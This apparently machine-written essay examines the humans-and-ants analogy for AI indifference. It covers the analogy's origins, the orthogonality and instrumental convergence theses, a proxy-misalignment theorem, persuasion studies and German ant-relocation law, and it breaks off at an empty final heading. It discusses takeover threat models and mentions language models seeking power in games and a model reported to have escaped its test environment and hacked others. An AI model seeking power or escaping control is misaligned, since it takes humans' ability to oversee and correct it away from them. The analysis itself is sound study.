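# The humans-and-ants analogy for AI indifference and its critics

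## The comparison and the people who have used it

The humans-and-ants analogy comes from the debate over the dangers of artificial intelligence. Someone who builds a large structure will probably destroy some ants without bearing them any ill will, and people who worry about very powerful AI say that it could destroy humanity in much the same way. The two best-known versions come from the physicist Stephen Hawking and from Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. Their versions date from different years, answer different questions, and involve different construction projects.

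Hawking used the analogy on 8 October 2015, when he posted answers to questions from Reddit users. One question came from a teacher of AI and robotics who kept having what the teacher called "The Terminator Conversation" in class. The teacher's view was that the press exaggerates the dangers, and that the real trouble is the unpredictability of code nobody fully understands, which has no motives and merely optimises a function that people wrote. The teacher added that the media often presented Hawking and Musk as believers in "evil AI", and asked whether the two views could be reconciled. Hawking agreed that the media often get it wrong. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. He told the teacher that you probably don't step on ants out of malice, but if you run a hydroelectric green energy project and the water will cover an anthill, "too bad for the ants". He asked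 that humanity not end up in the ants' position.

The physicist Max Tegmark (2015) reprinted the exchange on 12 October in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank on the risks of technology whose scientific advisory board included Hawking. The World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* gives the same answer under a much shorter question, "Is Artificial Intelligence evil?" The shorter version omits that the person Hawking was answering already thought the machines would not be evil, and had concluded from this that the danger was overblown.

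In Chris Paine's documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*, Elon Musk compares AI to road builders. He says that an AI with a goal would destroy humanity as a matter of course if humanity happened to be in its way, just as road builders who don't hate ants get rid of an anthill. Ducharme (2018), in *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*, reports that Musk promoted the film on Twitter on 6 April 2018. He had therefore made the comparison by then, though he may well have used it earlier in conversation.

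Musk returned to the analogy in 2020, on a *New York Times* podcast with the journalist Kara Swisher. She reminded him that he had once said AI would treat people like house cats, and that later, in his office, he had switched to anthills, which you don't kick over unless you're "kind of a jerk" but do roll over when you are making a highway. Tony transcribes the reply in *Elon Musk Podcast*, a post on a City University of New York blog. Musk said he had only been pointing out that AI does not need to hate people to destroy them. "You don't hate ants. You're just building a road," he said, and added that "It's a risk not a prediction."

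Musk did not switch completely from cats to ants. The article *Why Elon Musk Fears Artificial Intelligence* quotes him telling Swisher in November 2018, some months after the film, that the ratio of intelligence between AI and people would probably resemble the ratio between a person and a cat, "maybe bigger". That remark is about how much more intelligent than people an AI might be, while the house cat and anthill comparisons are about how it might treat them. Writers in this literature use animals to make both points, often in the same paragraph, which causes a good deal of confusion.

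### What the words mean

A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at practically every intellectual task. Some writers define it more broadly. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to extinction risk written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes economic and military capacities as well as scientific ones. The broader definition fits the ant analogy better, because a builder who floods an anthill relies on earthmovers and concrete as well as intelligence.

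Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what people want it to pursue, which is harder than giving it orders. In *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover* (Scientific American, October 2015), Tegmark illustrated the difficulty with King Midas. Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and it did, including his food and his daughter. A very capable machine that follows its instructions to the letter could go wrong in the same way without disliking anyone.

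Malice is wanting another's harm for its own sake. Indifference is giving another's welfare no weight, for or against, when choosing what to do. These two don't cover every way of killing an ant. A householder who puts down poison in the kitchen kills the ants deliberately, but only to protect his sugar. He would be just as happy if the colony moved out overnight, whereas a malicious person would be disappointed and the engineer at the dam might never find out that the ants had left.

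Killing on purpose is different from killing out of hatred, and also from destroying something in passing. The early versions of the comparison differ in which of these they describe.

### From pests to anthills

Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher then at Xiamen University in China, predicted a world war over whether to build intelligent machines. His 2008 conference paper, *The Artilect War*, calls the machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects, and divides humanity into Cosmists, who want to build them, and Terrans, who would go to war to prevent it. The Terrans' main argument is that artilects, once far superior to people, "may begin to see us as grossly inferior pests" and decide to wipe them out. De Garis attributes this argument to the Terrans and describes himself as highly ambivalent about building artilects.

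De Garis's version has no anthill, and the artilects kill people deliberately, as pests, after forming a low opinion of them. Hawking's engineer has no opinion of the ants at all. The two writers also differ on what being ignored would mean. De Garis's Terran politicians hope that the artilects will leave the planet "in search of bigger things and ignore puny humans", which would let humanity escape. In Hawking's version, the ants drown because the engineer ignores them while building a dam where they live.

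In the same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute now called MIRI, wrote the sentence that later writers on indifference quote most. In a chapter on AI and global risk, he wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else. He doesn't mention insects either, and the relation he describes differs slightly from the one in the construction stories. A dam builder wants only the valley and has no use for the bodies of ants, but Yudkowsky's AI can use people as raw material, so it has a reason to seek them out.

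Ant comparisons became common in 2015. On 27 January, in *The AI Revolution*, a long illustrated post on the blog Wait But Why, Urban (2015) drew the range of animal intelligence as a staircase, with chimps a little below people and ants well below both. A machine near the top "would be to us as we are to ants". In Urban's example, the machine tries for years to teach people the simplest part of what it knows, and fails. It is hardly indifferent to them, and it isn't building anything. Urban uses ants to illustrate the capability gap, the difference between two parties in what they can understand and do. The staircase doesn't show whether a large gap produces neglect.

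Speaking to the *Australian Financial Review* in March 2015, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak asked whether people would be the gods, the family pets, or ants that get stepped on. He said he didn't know. His wording leaves open whether the ants are stepped on out of carelessness or spite.

In a *Scientific American* interview, Tegmark asked the columnist David Pogue whether he would stomp on an ant on the sidewalk "just for kicks". Pogue said no. Tegmark then asked him to imagine running a large hydroelectric project that will bring green energy to a region, and finding an anthill in the flood zone just before turning the water on. You would flood the anthill without hating the ants, because your goals "weren't aligned with the goals of the ants, and you were more powerful". Hawking's example is almost word for word the same, including the green energy and the closing wish that people not end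 up in the ants' position. Both appeared in October 2015, and neither man credits the other, so the dates don't show who had the idea first.

Tegmark's version adds two things. His engineer finds the anthill before the water comes, so he knows what he is about to do and could still stop. Tegmark also states outright that the engineer is stronger than the ants, which Hawking implies with the word "competence". This strength is relevant because the engineer's misaligned goals would not matter much to the ants if they could stop the dam.

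Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and author, used the ant comparison in a 2016 TED talk. Davey (2016) reports in *Sam Harris TED Talk* that Harris said people don't hate ants, but whenever the ants' presence "seriously conflicts with one of our goals" people "annihilate them without a qualm". He worried that machines, conscious or not, could one day treat people "with similar disregard". Because the passage doesn't mention a specific project such as a dam or a road, it covers ants killed deliberately as pests in a kitchen as well as ants killed by construction. It therefore includes the pest control in de Garis's version, but without the contempt. Harris's "whenever" also makes this a general claim about how people treat ants, while Hawking described only one engineer and one anthill.

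### Two uses of one analogy

An analogy puts a familiar case, the source, beside a less familiar one, the target, and carries features from the first to the second. Here the source is a builder and a colony of ants, and the target is a superintelligence and humanity. Leaving the pests aside, the features that Hawking, Tegmark and Musk carry across are roughly these:

1. There is a large capability gap between the two parties.
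2. There is a goal conflict, meaning that the stronger party's best way to its goal damages what the weaker party needs.
3. The stronger party is indifferent to the weaker one.

In the analogy, humans end up destroying the ants. What a speaker can justifiably say about whether AI would destroy humans depends on what they are using the analogy for.

The illustrative use of the analogy is modest, since it is meant only to show that harm is possible without malice. One anthill destroyed by builders is enough to show that malice is not a general requirement for harm, though many people assume that a machine would have to turn evil before it could be a threat. The point holds whether or not most builders destroy the nests they find, and however ants are doing as a group. Similarly, one careful person ruined by a bank's error proves that people can go bankrupt through no fault of their own, but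 doesn't show how many bankruptcies happen that way.

The analogy needs more support when it is used as a reason to expect that AI will treat people as people treat ants. Human projects must harm ants with some regularity, and the relationship between AI and people must resemble the one between people and ants in whatever causes that harm. The argument is weaker if builders often move the nests, or if people differ from ants in a way that would give an AI a reason to hold back or give people a means of making it do so. The three features on the list also need independent support, because the story of the dam simply stipulates them. Being able to imagine an engineer who cares nothing for ants is no evidence that an AI will have the same attitude to people.

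Read as written, most of the famous versions are illustrative. Musk says so explicitly. Hawking makes his conditional, saying that if the AI's goals "aren't aligned with ours, we're in trouble". Harris says "could", though his "whenever" describes the kind of regularity an evidential argument would need, and his listeners could understandably hear a forecast. This shift from illustration to forecast is worth watching for, because people remember the anthill long after they have forgotten the condition attached to it.

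People who forecast human extinction from AI usually have grounds other than the ant analogy. Bensinger and colleagues argue that extinction is the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like current methods. They give four claims in support: AI progress has no ceiling at the human level, a superintelligence is very likely to behave in a goal-oriented way, it is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and building one with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. Each claim is open to dispute, but none uses the ant analogy. Showing that people are unlike ants therefore does not refute the argument, and citing the analogy does not make its conclusion more probable.

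### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

By the mid-2020s, the point about AI indifference was common enough that writers could make it without mentioning ants. *Going to hell in a handcart pushed by sentient AI*, a September 2025 column in The Irish Times about Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, warned that AI "will turn on us, inadvertently or nonchalantly". The two adverbs could describe Hawking's engineer, but "turn on" suggests a hostility that the engineer doesn't feel toward the ants.

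A year later AI extinction became front-page news. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, saying that it and his former employer OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) puts the audience for his posts at 100 million. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for human extinction from AI within the next decade. The widely quoted remarks from Coxon and Hubinger didn't use the ant analogy, but the idea behind it appeared elsewhere in the debate. For *How AI thinks it might end humans*, Cribb (2026) put the question to ChatGPT in October, and it answered that an AI "wouldn't necessarily need to hate humans or become conscious to be dangerous". This is close to what Musk and Harris had said years before.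 A chatbot learns from text that people have written, so the answer is better evidence of how widely the idea has spread than of what any AI will do.

The sceptics that autumn mostly criticised things other than the analogy. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else, and complains that Hawking's "regular prophecies" got "guru-like gravitas". That is a fair reason not to trust a probability just because an insider or a famous physicist announced it. It doesn't weaken the analogy as an illustration, because anyone can check it against what happens to ants on a building site without knowing who Hawking was.

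The journalist Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, comes closer. He believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value its continued existence, and "would *not* seek to exterminate us deliberately". The second claim answers de Garis but not Hawking, whose engineer never sought to exterminate the ants. The first, if true, answers Hawking too, because an engineer who values the anthill is no longer indifferent to it. But in that passage Franzen offers it as a belief, and someone like Yudkowsky would not grant that an intelligent AI would therefore value people.

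Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, objects that too much of the discussion jumps from an AI becoming vastly more intelligent than people to its exterminating them, as if the steps between were self-evident. Even an AI that came to see people as a threat, he writes, could negotiate with them, deter them, make itself indispensable, or leave for a solar system full of unused matter and energy. The complaint about missing steps is a good one, and the dam analogy cannot supply them. But most of his alternatives are ways of handling an opponent, and the engineer does not regard the ants as one, so a longer list of strategies does not obviously help them. The option of leaving does bear on the analogy, because a builder with somewhere better to build might never touch the valley.

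## The flooded anthill and harm without hatred

Kornetzke's complaint about missing steps has a straightforward answer in the case of the ants, because Hawking's story is short enough to write out in full:

1. The builder has a goal, which is to generate electricity.
2. The best plan for reaching that goal uses something the ants need, which is the ground they live in.
3. The ants' welfare has no weight in the builder's choice of plan.
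4. The ants cannot stop the plan.
5. So the ants die.

The conclusion follows if we also assume that the builder goes through with the plan and that the ants can't live anywhere else. None of the steps involves hatred. If the builder did hate ants, the colony in the valley would be no worse off, though colonies on the hillside above the waterline would be in danger too.

The analogy supports the step from the four premises to the conclusion, but it only assumes that the premises hold for a superintelligence and people.

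Even the first premise is disputed. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, and 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own. The fourth premise depends on how large the capability gap becomes. Bensinger and colleagues divide their argument at much the same point, into what a misaligned superintelligence would be motivated to do and whether it could succeed. Their version of the comparison uses crabgrass on a construction site instead of ants. Hardly anyone thinks crabgrass has a welfare to ignore, which makes indifference to it easy to accept but also makes it a poorer stand-in for people.

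Hawking offered some support for the second and third premises in another answer from the same session, which Tegmark reprinted. A biologist had objected that living things compete for resources because natural selection has shaped them to reproduce, and that an AI need not be interested in reproducing. Hawking agreed that a designed AI could in principle have any drives or goals. But he thought an extremely intelligent one would probably develop a drive to survive and acquire resources as a step toward whatever goal it had, which could cause problems for the people whose resources it took. He credited the point to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro.

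The two halves of that reply correspond to two theses that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012. The orthogonality thesis, which bears on the third premise, holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently. The instrumental convergence thesis, which bears on the second premise, holds that agents with very different goals will seek many of the same things as means to those goals.

### Can a very intelligent agent have any goal?

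An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an agent could in principle have more or less any final goal however intelligent it was, including a silly one such as making as many paperclips as possible.

The idea is much older than AI. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) relates it to David Hume's view that reason serves the passions and cannot produce them, and concludes that good goals will not emerge automatically as a system gets smarter. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that having a goal means preferring one outcome to another, and that anything able to hold that preference could have held the opposite one. An engineer who knows how to flood a valley also knows how to keep it dry, and that knowledge doesn't determine which she wants.

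The orthogonality thesis is easy to overstate if Bostrom's qualifiers, "in principle" and "more or less", are dropped. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version, on which nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, from a weak version, on which nearly every pairing is possible in some environment or other. The paper offers counterexamples only to the strong version. Neither version gives the probability that a company training an AI will end up with an indifferent one. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) takes the thesis to mean that making a system very good at working out means to ends does not ensure that it will care about human welfare. The thesis therefore shows only that the third premise could be true of an AI.

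The main objection is that the thesis relies on too narrow an idea of intelligence. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that working out which goals are worth pursuing could count as a form of intelligence, so an intelligent agent might reject a foolish goal it was given. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a related objection, that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. In their view, predictions of superintelligence are about general intelligence, which includes reflecting on one's goals, but the claim that intelligence is compatible with any goal is only about instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving goals.

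Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the paperclip machine needs only instrumental intelligence, since that is the kind that is good at achieving goals. This seems right about the danger. If only agents that choose their goals wisely count as "intelligent", then the worry is about a very capable machine that doesn't meet that definition.

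Hawking's dam example can also be used to answer the critics. The engineer is a human who can reflect in all the ways they have in mind, and most people would, on reflection, approve of the goal of green energy, but the ants still drown. Reflecting on one's goals helps the ants only if it leads to caring about them, and a person can reflect conscientiously for a whole career without coming to care about ants.

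*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a different argument against separating intelligence from values. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to keep organisms alive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and intelligence therefore includes values. That may well be true of animals, but those values concern the organism's own survival and flourishing, and humans, whose intelligence evolved this way, are still willing to flood anthills.

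### Do most goals call for the same resources?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell observed, in an often-quoted line, that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee therefore has a reason to stay switched on. Lists of such instrumental goals usually include survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, and acquiring resources.

If the thesis is true, it does something for the argument that the dam can't do. Hawking's engineer happens to need this particular valley, and another engineer might have built a wind farm on a hill. Bensinger and colleagues argue that people live on air, sunlight, water and food, all of them matter or energy that would help with almost any other project, so one can predict a goal conflict without knowing what the AI's goal is. (Whether an AI would in fact need the same things as people is a further question, and the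 case of ants and humans gives some reason for doubt.)

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the thesis conflates claims of very different strength. It is one claim that power or resources would help an agent reach its goals, and another that the agent will pursue them. The argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that agents will probably pursue power or resources so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others.

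This is a good objection to anyone who argues directly from usefulness to disaster. It is much weaker against the five-step argument, because the third premise removes the scruples that stop Thorstad from robbing the bank. An agent that gives other people's welfare no weight, has no attachment to the law and is certain not to be caught has no obvious reason not to take the money.

Nate Soares also treats the argument as depending on the AI's indifference, though he and Thorstad disagree about how likely that indifference is. His post *But why would the AI kill us?* addresses why an AI that is completely indifferent to people wouldn't leave them alone and mine asteroids. He answers that it could mine asteroids and also take the energy in Earth's living things, which would be worthwhile if that energy exceeded the energy needed to collect it, however much was available elsewhere. When commenters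 pressed him on whether an AI might care about people a little, he acknowledged that the post did not argue that point, and that the case for everyone dying also requires that the AI is unlikely to care about people at all.

Several researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. The best-known result, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, concerns an agent that moves among a finite set of states and collects a reward in each. Any given set of rewards can be shuffled among the states. If one move leads to a region with more options than another move does, the first move is the better choice under at least as many of these shufflings as the second. Being switched off is a single state with no way out, so it tends to be the worse choice.

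Thorstad answers with a scenario he calls Dreamland, in which a large network of harmless states replaces the single shutdown state. In each state the agent does something like counting sheep, and it can move freely among them but never leave. By the same method of counting, most agents now prefer Dreamland to the outside world. So either there is an easy fix for the danger, or we can learn little about how an agent with one particular set of goals will behave by counting shuffled rewards. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second option, which is surely more believable.

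Tarsney takes a position between the two camps. He calls something a convergent instrumental goal if most agents with randomly drawn final goals would pursue it. Power, defined in any of several ways, qualifies. But he proves that no such goal can rank all the options an agent might face, so in many situations, knowing that agents tend to seek power doesn't help predict what a particular agent will do. The predictions are better for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, and the dam engineer is in that position relative to the ants.

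There is also a little experimental evidence. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites a study in which language models tuned to maximise their reward in games took the most power-seeking actions. We would expect this from instrumental convergence, although a game can be written to reward seizing power.

### What happens to whatever the goal leaves out

A theorem about badly specified goals is close to a formal version of the dam example. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by L attributes that a person values, each with a minimum level. The attributes share limited resources, so a cost function C rises whenever any attribute rises, and only states with C at or below zero are possible. The person's utility U also rises with every attribute, but the person gives a robot a proxy utility that depends on only J of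 them, where J is smaller than L. The robot then increases this proxy for as long as it can.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly. This would free some of the budget without changing the proxy, which doesn't depend on that attribute. The robot could then raise the proxy by using the freed budget on an attribute the proxy includes, so the state would not be final.

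The result depends on three conditions: more of any included attribute always scores higher on the proxy, lowering any omitted attribute frees something the robot can use elsewhere, and the process converges. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the theorem unsurprising and point out that the final state might not be bad, since even the lowest possible level of an omitted attribute can be acceptable.

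Their second theorem deals with real harm. For any level of human utility, however low, pursuing the proxy to the end will push utility to that level or below, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every such proxy exactly when the possible states that reach any given level of utility form a compact set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Given some technical assumptions, this condition is met if each attribute adds less and less utility, relative to the resources it requires, as the amount of it grows.

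In the valley, the attributes are electricity and ant habitat, the budget is land, and the engineer's objective omits the habitat. The match isn't perfect, because the theorem is about a person whose own instructions left something out, and the ants never gave the engineer instructions. People are better placed because they can instruct the robot, and the paper's remedies rely on this. One remedy requires the robot to hold every omitted attribute constant, which works in theory but is hard to arrange when nobody has a full list. In another, the person watches and revises the proxy at regular intervals, or switches the robot off. This guarantees improvement for a time if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with human reactions and doesn't interfere with the revisions. This remedy fails if the fourth premise holds, since people who can't stop the plan can't revise it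 either.

Later work has questioned whether an advanced AI's goal would be as crude as the proxy in this model. Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone alive tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already far from the best available, it refused, explaining that the purpose was to save lives and reduce suffering. He concludes that one can't just assume a superintelligence would need its goals in such a primitive form. A chat reply is weak evidence of what a system would do with a laboratory, but it counts against the idea that a machine can't infer what its instructions leave unsaid. It also shifts the concern from whether the machine understands those unstated aims to how much weight it gives them.

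### A valley of one hundred hectares

A small example shows how the weight matters. A builder owns a valley of 100 hectares and floods x of them, and ants live on the rest. Flooding x hectares is worth 10√x to the builder, so the first hectare brings in 10 units and the hundredth about half a unit. The builder also gives each hectare of ants a weight w, and therefore chooses x to maximise

10√x + w(100 − x).

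One more flooded hectare adds 5/√x to the first term and subtracts w from the second. The gain and loss are equal at x = 25/w². When w is 0.5 or less, that formula gives 100 hectares or more, so the builder floods everything.

| Weight on each ant hectare (w) | Hectares flooded | Hectares left to the ants | Builder's gain from the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (hatred) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0 (indifference) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
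| 0.4 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 69.4 | 30.6 | 83.3 |
| 1 | 25 | 75 | 50 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 93.75 | 25 |

The first three builders have quite different attitudes to ants. One would pay to be rid of them, one never thinks about them, and one would honestly prefer them to live. All three flood the whole valley. The third builder's concern is real, but even the last hectare of water is worth more to that builder than a hectare of ants. (Whether a slight concern would be enough to save people depends on how much saving them would cost.)

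Now suppose that the turbines can use only 40 hectares of water and that flooding more would take a little more concrete. The indifferent builder stops at 40 hectares, so the ants on the other 60 survive. This case breaks the theorem's condition that more is always better. It is also the only version of the example in which hatred makes a difference, because the builder with a weight of −1 would pay for the extra concrete to flood the other 60 hectares.

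The anthill example illustrates well that the absence of hatred is no protection. If the builder can use the whole valley, replacing one who hates ants with one who is indifferent saves no ants. In this example, the ants survive if the builder values them enough or happens to want less land than there is. Someone who argues that AI is safe because a machine can't hate has ruled out only the builder who hates ants, in the first row of the table.

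### How audiences respond

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on the anthill itself. There are several on its close relatives, and the effects are mostly small.

In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander assigned each of about three thousand readers either one of four essays on AI risk or an unrelated control essay. One of the four was *The Road to Superintelligence*, a companion to the post in which Urban drew his staircase. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that concern rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale, and that about two-thirds of the increase remained a month later. The four essays' effects did not differ significantly. When readers were asked how likely a superintelligent AI was to "turn hostile to humanity", the average answer rose from 6.4 to 6.8. So even a careful survey measured the danger as hostility, the assumption Hawking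 was trying to correct.

The research group AI Impacts polled around 570 Americans on short arguments for AI risk, whose wording appears in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. The two nearest to the anthill are "competent non-aligned agents", about highly capable systems whose goals are incompatible with human welfare, and "second species", about AI coming to dominate people as people dominate other animals. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* reports that the average estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment rose by about 1.3% in the main poll of 500. About 20% of participants raised their estimates and 15% lowered them. A control argument, that AI might contribute a lot to music production, did about as well as many of the real ones. In a small first round, where each argument came with counterarguments, three times as many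 people lowered their estimates as raised them. The organisers call the poll scrappy, and because the answers depended so little on what the arguments said, they don't show much about which argument is best.

Larger effects come from studies with weaker designs. Noah Wilson ran a pilot with a three-minute explainer built on a different analogy, the researcher Ajeya Cotra's story of a child who inherits a company and has to hire adults to run it. Afterwards, 52% of readers said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers 89 people gave before and after hearing Soares speak at Harvard. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the fifteen who knew little about the subject beforehand, the average rose by 12 points. None of the ten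 self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the paper, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Messages about extinction also do worse than messages on other themes. Among the 1,063 respondents in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), existential risk was the weakest message in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the strongest. Political scientists at the University of Zurich found in three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain that participants were much more worried about present harms than about a future catastrophe. An actual event may persuade people better than a thought experiment. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in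 which warnings from Musk and other industry leaders failed to convince conservatives. When the researchers replaced the warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, participants no longer found catastrophic risk far-fetched.

Many experts are unfamiliar with the reasoning behind the anthill analogy. In Field's survey, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the argument might make people worry, or worried people might look it up.

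The mistake the anthill analogy corrects may also be less common than the analogy's popularity suggests. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorted the reasons people gave for rejecting a public statement that ranked AI extinction risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many had other priorities, and 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Only 5% answered that AI could not cause harm because it was not sentient, sophisticated or autonomous, and lack of sentience is only one of those three reasons.

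## What builders do with real anthills

Nobody in Hawking's story considers moving the ants, but in Germany the engineer might have to, because the law protects some kinds of ant and builders generally need permission to touch a protected nest. This matters when the analogy is used as evidence, because the argument then relies on builders regularly destroying the nests they find.

### Nests on German building sites

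Musk's own company, Tesla, planned to move ants to build its first European car factory. In February 2020, less than two years after the film in which Musk compared AI to road builders, it began clearing 92 hectares of forest for the factory at Grünheide, near Berlin. The Local's *Bats, birds and ants evicted for new Tesla plant near Berlin* reports that Tesla had to relocate forest ants, reptiles and five bats, and that workers would dig out numerous ant colonies with shovels and small diggers. According to Clean Energy Wire's *Tesla searches for bats and resettles ants in preparation for German gigafactory*, the company's published list of protection measures included relocating the ants and providing 400 birdhouses. Tesla announced these plans after environmentalists had objected to the clearing, so they are weak evidence of how Musk feels about ants.

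A single nest caused more trouble in Berlin. The Groth Group, a property developer, plans 2,500 flats for about 6,000 people on a former American military training ground in Lichterfelde-Süd. In July 2025 a nest of *Formica polyctena*, a red wood ant, turned up there. The developer applied to move it, and the district refused. The Berliner's *Construction of 2,500 Berlin apartments blocked… by ants?* explains that nests may be moved only between mid-March and mid-May, so that the colony has time to prepare its new home for winter.

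The headlines about ants blocking 2,500 flats overstate what one nest did. Berlinboxx's *Ameisennest blockiert Neubausiedlung* (2025) notes that building should have started five years earlier, and that the developer first had to move 993 sand lizards. The district's environment office also agreed to an arrangement that would let some work continue, based on a 25-metre radius around the nest. Thomas Groth, the developer, said only that he couldn't rule out delays. Urban Aykal, the Green councillor for conservation, objected to clearing wildlife "in advance" for work that might be years away, and doubted that building would begin in spring 2026 even without the anthill. The Berliner suggests the company was using the dispute to press the city for construction permits.

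Motorway construction is the closest match to Musk's version of the analogy. Südwest Presse's *A8-Ausbau bei Elchingen* (2026) describes how ten ant colonies had to be moved from a wood near Ulm in July 2026, before work to widen the A8 motorway began in the autumn. Franz Gregetz, a volunteer-style "ant warden" like those many German districts rely on, packed them into a plastic barrel with twigs and spruce needles.

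Germany's national railway, Deutsche Bahn, also moves ant nests. Its *Protection even for the smallest* describes how the company moved two nests from Karower Kreuz station in Berlin in large paper bags to a new site, where a ring of sugar fed the ants until they settled in. The company moved another nest before starting work on a bridge over the river Nuthe in Brandenburg.

Some districts now move nests routinely. In Heidekreis, in Lower Saxony, two wardens began work in March 2021 and had few calls in their first year. By September 2026 they had completed 100 moves, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *100 Ameisen-Umzüge sind geschafft* (2026).

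In all of these cases, somebody noticed the nest. A colony that an excavator crushes unseen doesn't get into the newspaper or onto a railway company's sustainability page. So we know that builders sometimes go to some trouble over ants, but not what share of nests on building sites gets this treatment.

### Which ants the law protects

The main rule is section 44 of Germany's Federal Nature Conservation Act. According to LANA (2023), a working group of federal and state conservation authorities, it forbids anyone to catch, injure or kill wild animals of "specially protected" species. It also forbids destroying the places where they breed or rest, which for ants means the nest. A smaller group of "strictly protected" species is also protected from serious disturbance at sensitive times of year, according to LUBW, the environment agency of Baden-Württemberg.

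A separate ordinance lists the species. Landesforstanstalt Eberswalde's *Rote Waldameisen* (2006), a leaflet for forest owners from the Brandenburg forest service, explains that the 2005 version covers all red wood ants except the blood-red robber ant. If a builder can't avoid a nest of a listed species, the conservation authority decides case by case whether to permit a rescue move. According to the leaflet, trained foresters, members of ant-protection associations or other specialists should carry out the move.

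Before any digging, the Bavarian town of Schwandorf tells builders to map the wood ant colonies by walking the whole site, including open grassland, where meadow ants live. Builders must then mark every nest, including those along the access roads, because machines can easily destroy a nest under snow. Nests cannot be moved in winter.

Germany has 111 ant species, and the ordinance protects only about a dozen of them. Someone who lays a patio over ordinary garden ants doesn't need an ant warden. The law also prohibits killing any wild animal without a reasonable cause, but building something will usually count as one.

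People protect wood ants largely for the sake of the forest. Rarity doesn't explain the selection very well. Deutsche Bahn calls its ants highly endangered, but Rote-Liste-Zentrum, which publishes the German Red List of threatened species, rates *Formica polyctena*, the ant that held up the Berlin flats, as "least concern". The unprotected robber ant has the same rating. Brandenburg's foresters like wood ants because they eat forest pests. One colony can bring in as many as 4,500 pine beauty moth caterpillars in a day, and groups of trees near wood ant nests sometimes stay green while caterpillars strip the pines around them. The ants also spread the seeds of many woodland plants and are food for woodpeckers.

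Ants that people find harmful get the opposite treatment. In July 2026, pest controllers were trying to exterminate an invasive *Tapinoma* species in the car park of a DIY store in Stuttgart. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Invasive Insekten in Stuttgart* (2026) reports progress, though nobody knew whether they could eliminate the infestation completely. A few weeks later, a state environment official toured the region to learn about ways to contain *Tapinoma*. The headline of Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Gemeinsames Forschungsprojekt* (2026) quotes the view that "we must learn to live with Tapinoma".

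The protection may also be weaker than the Berlin dispute suggests. EGE, a German owl-conservation group, counts 2,585 specially or strictly protected species in Germany, but says the legislature has narrowed the bans to 598 species for farming, forestry, fishing and certain kinds of building project. Wood ants are protected under the national ordinance, not European law, so they are probably not among the 598. If so, a builder with a fully approved project may face conditions attached to the approval, but not the ban itself.

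In Britain, the same ants have no legal protection, so whether a builder is legally required to consider a colony of *Formica rufa* depends on the country. The Cairngorms National Park Authority's *Wood Ant Translocation Guidance* says that British ecologists consider it good practice not to harm wood ants deliberately, and that public bodies have a general duty to conserve wildlife.

### Whether moved nests survive

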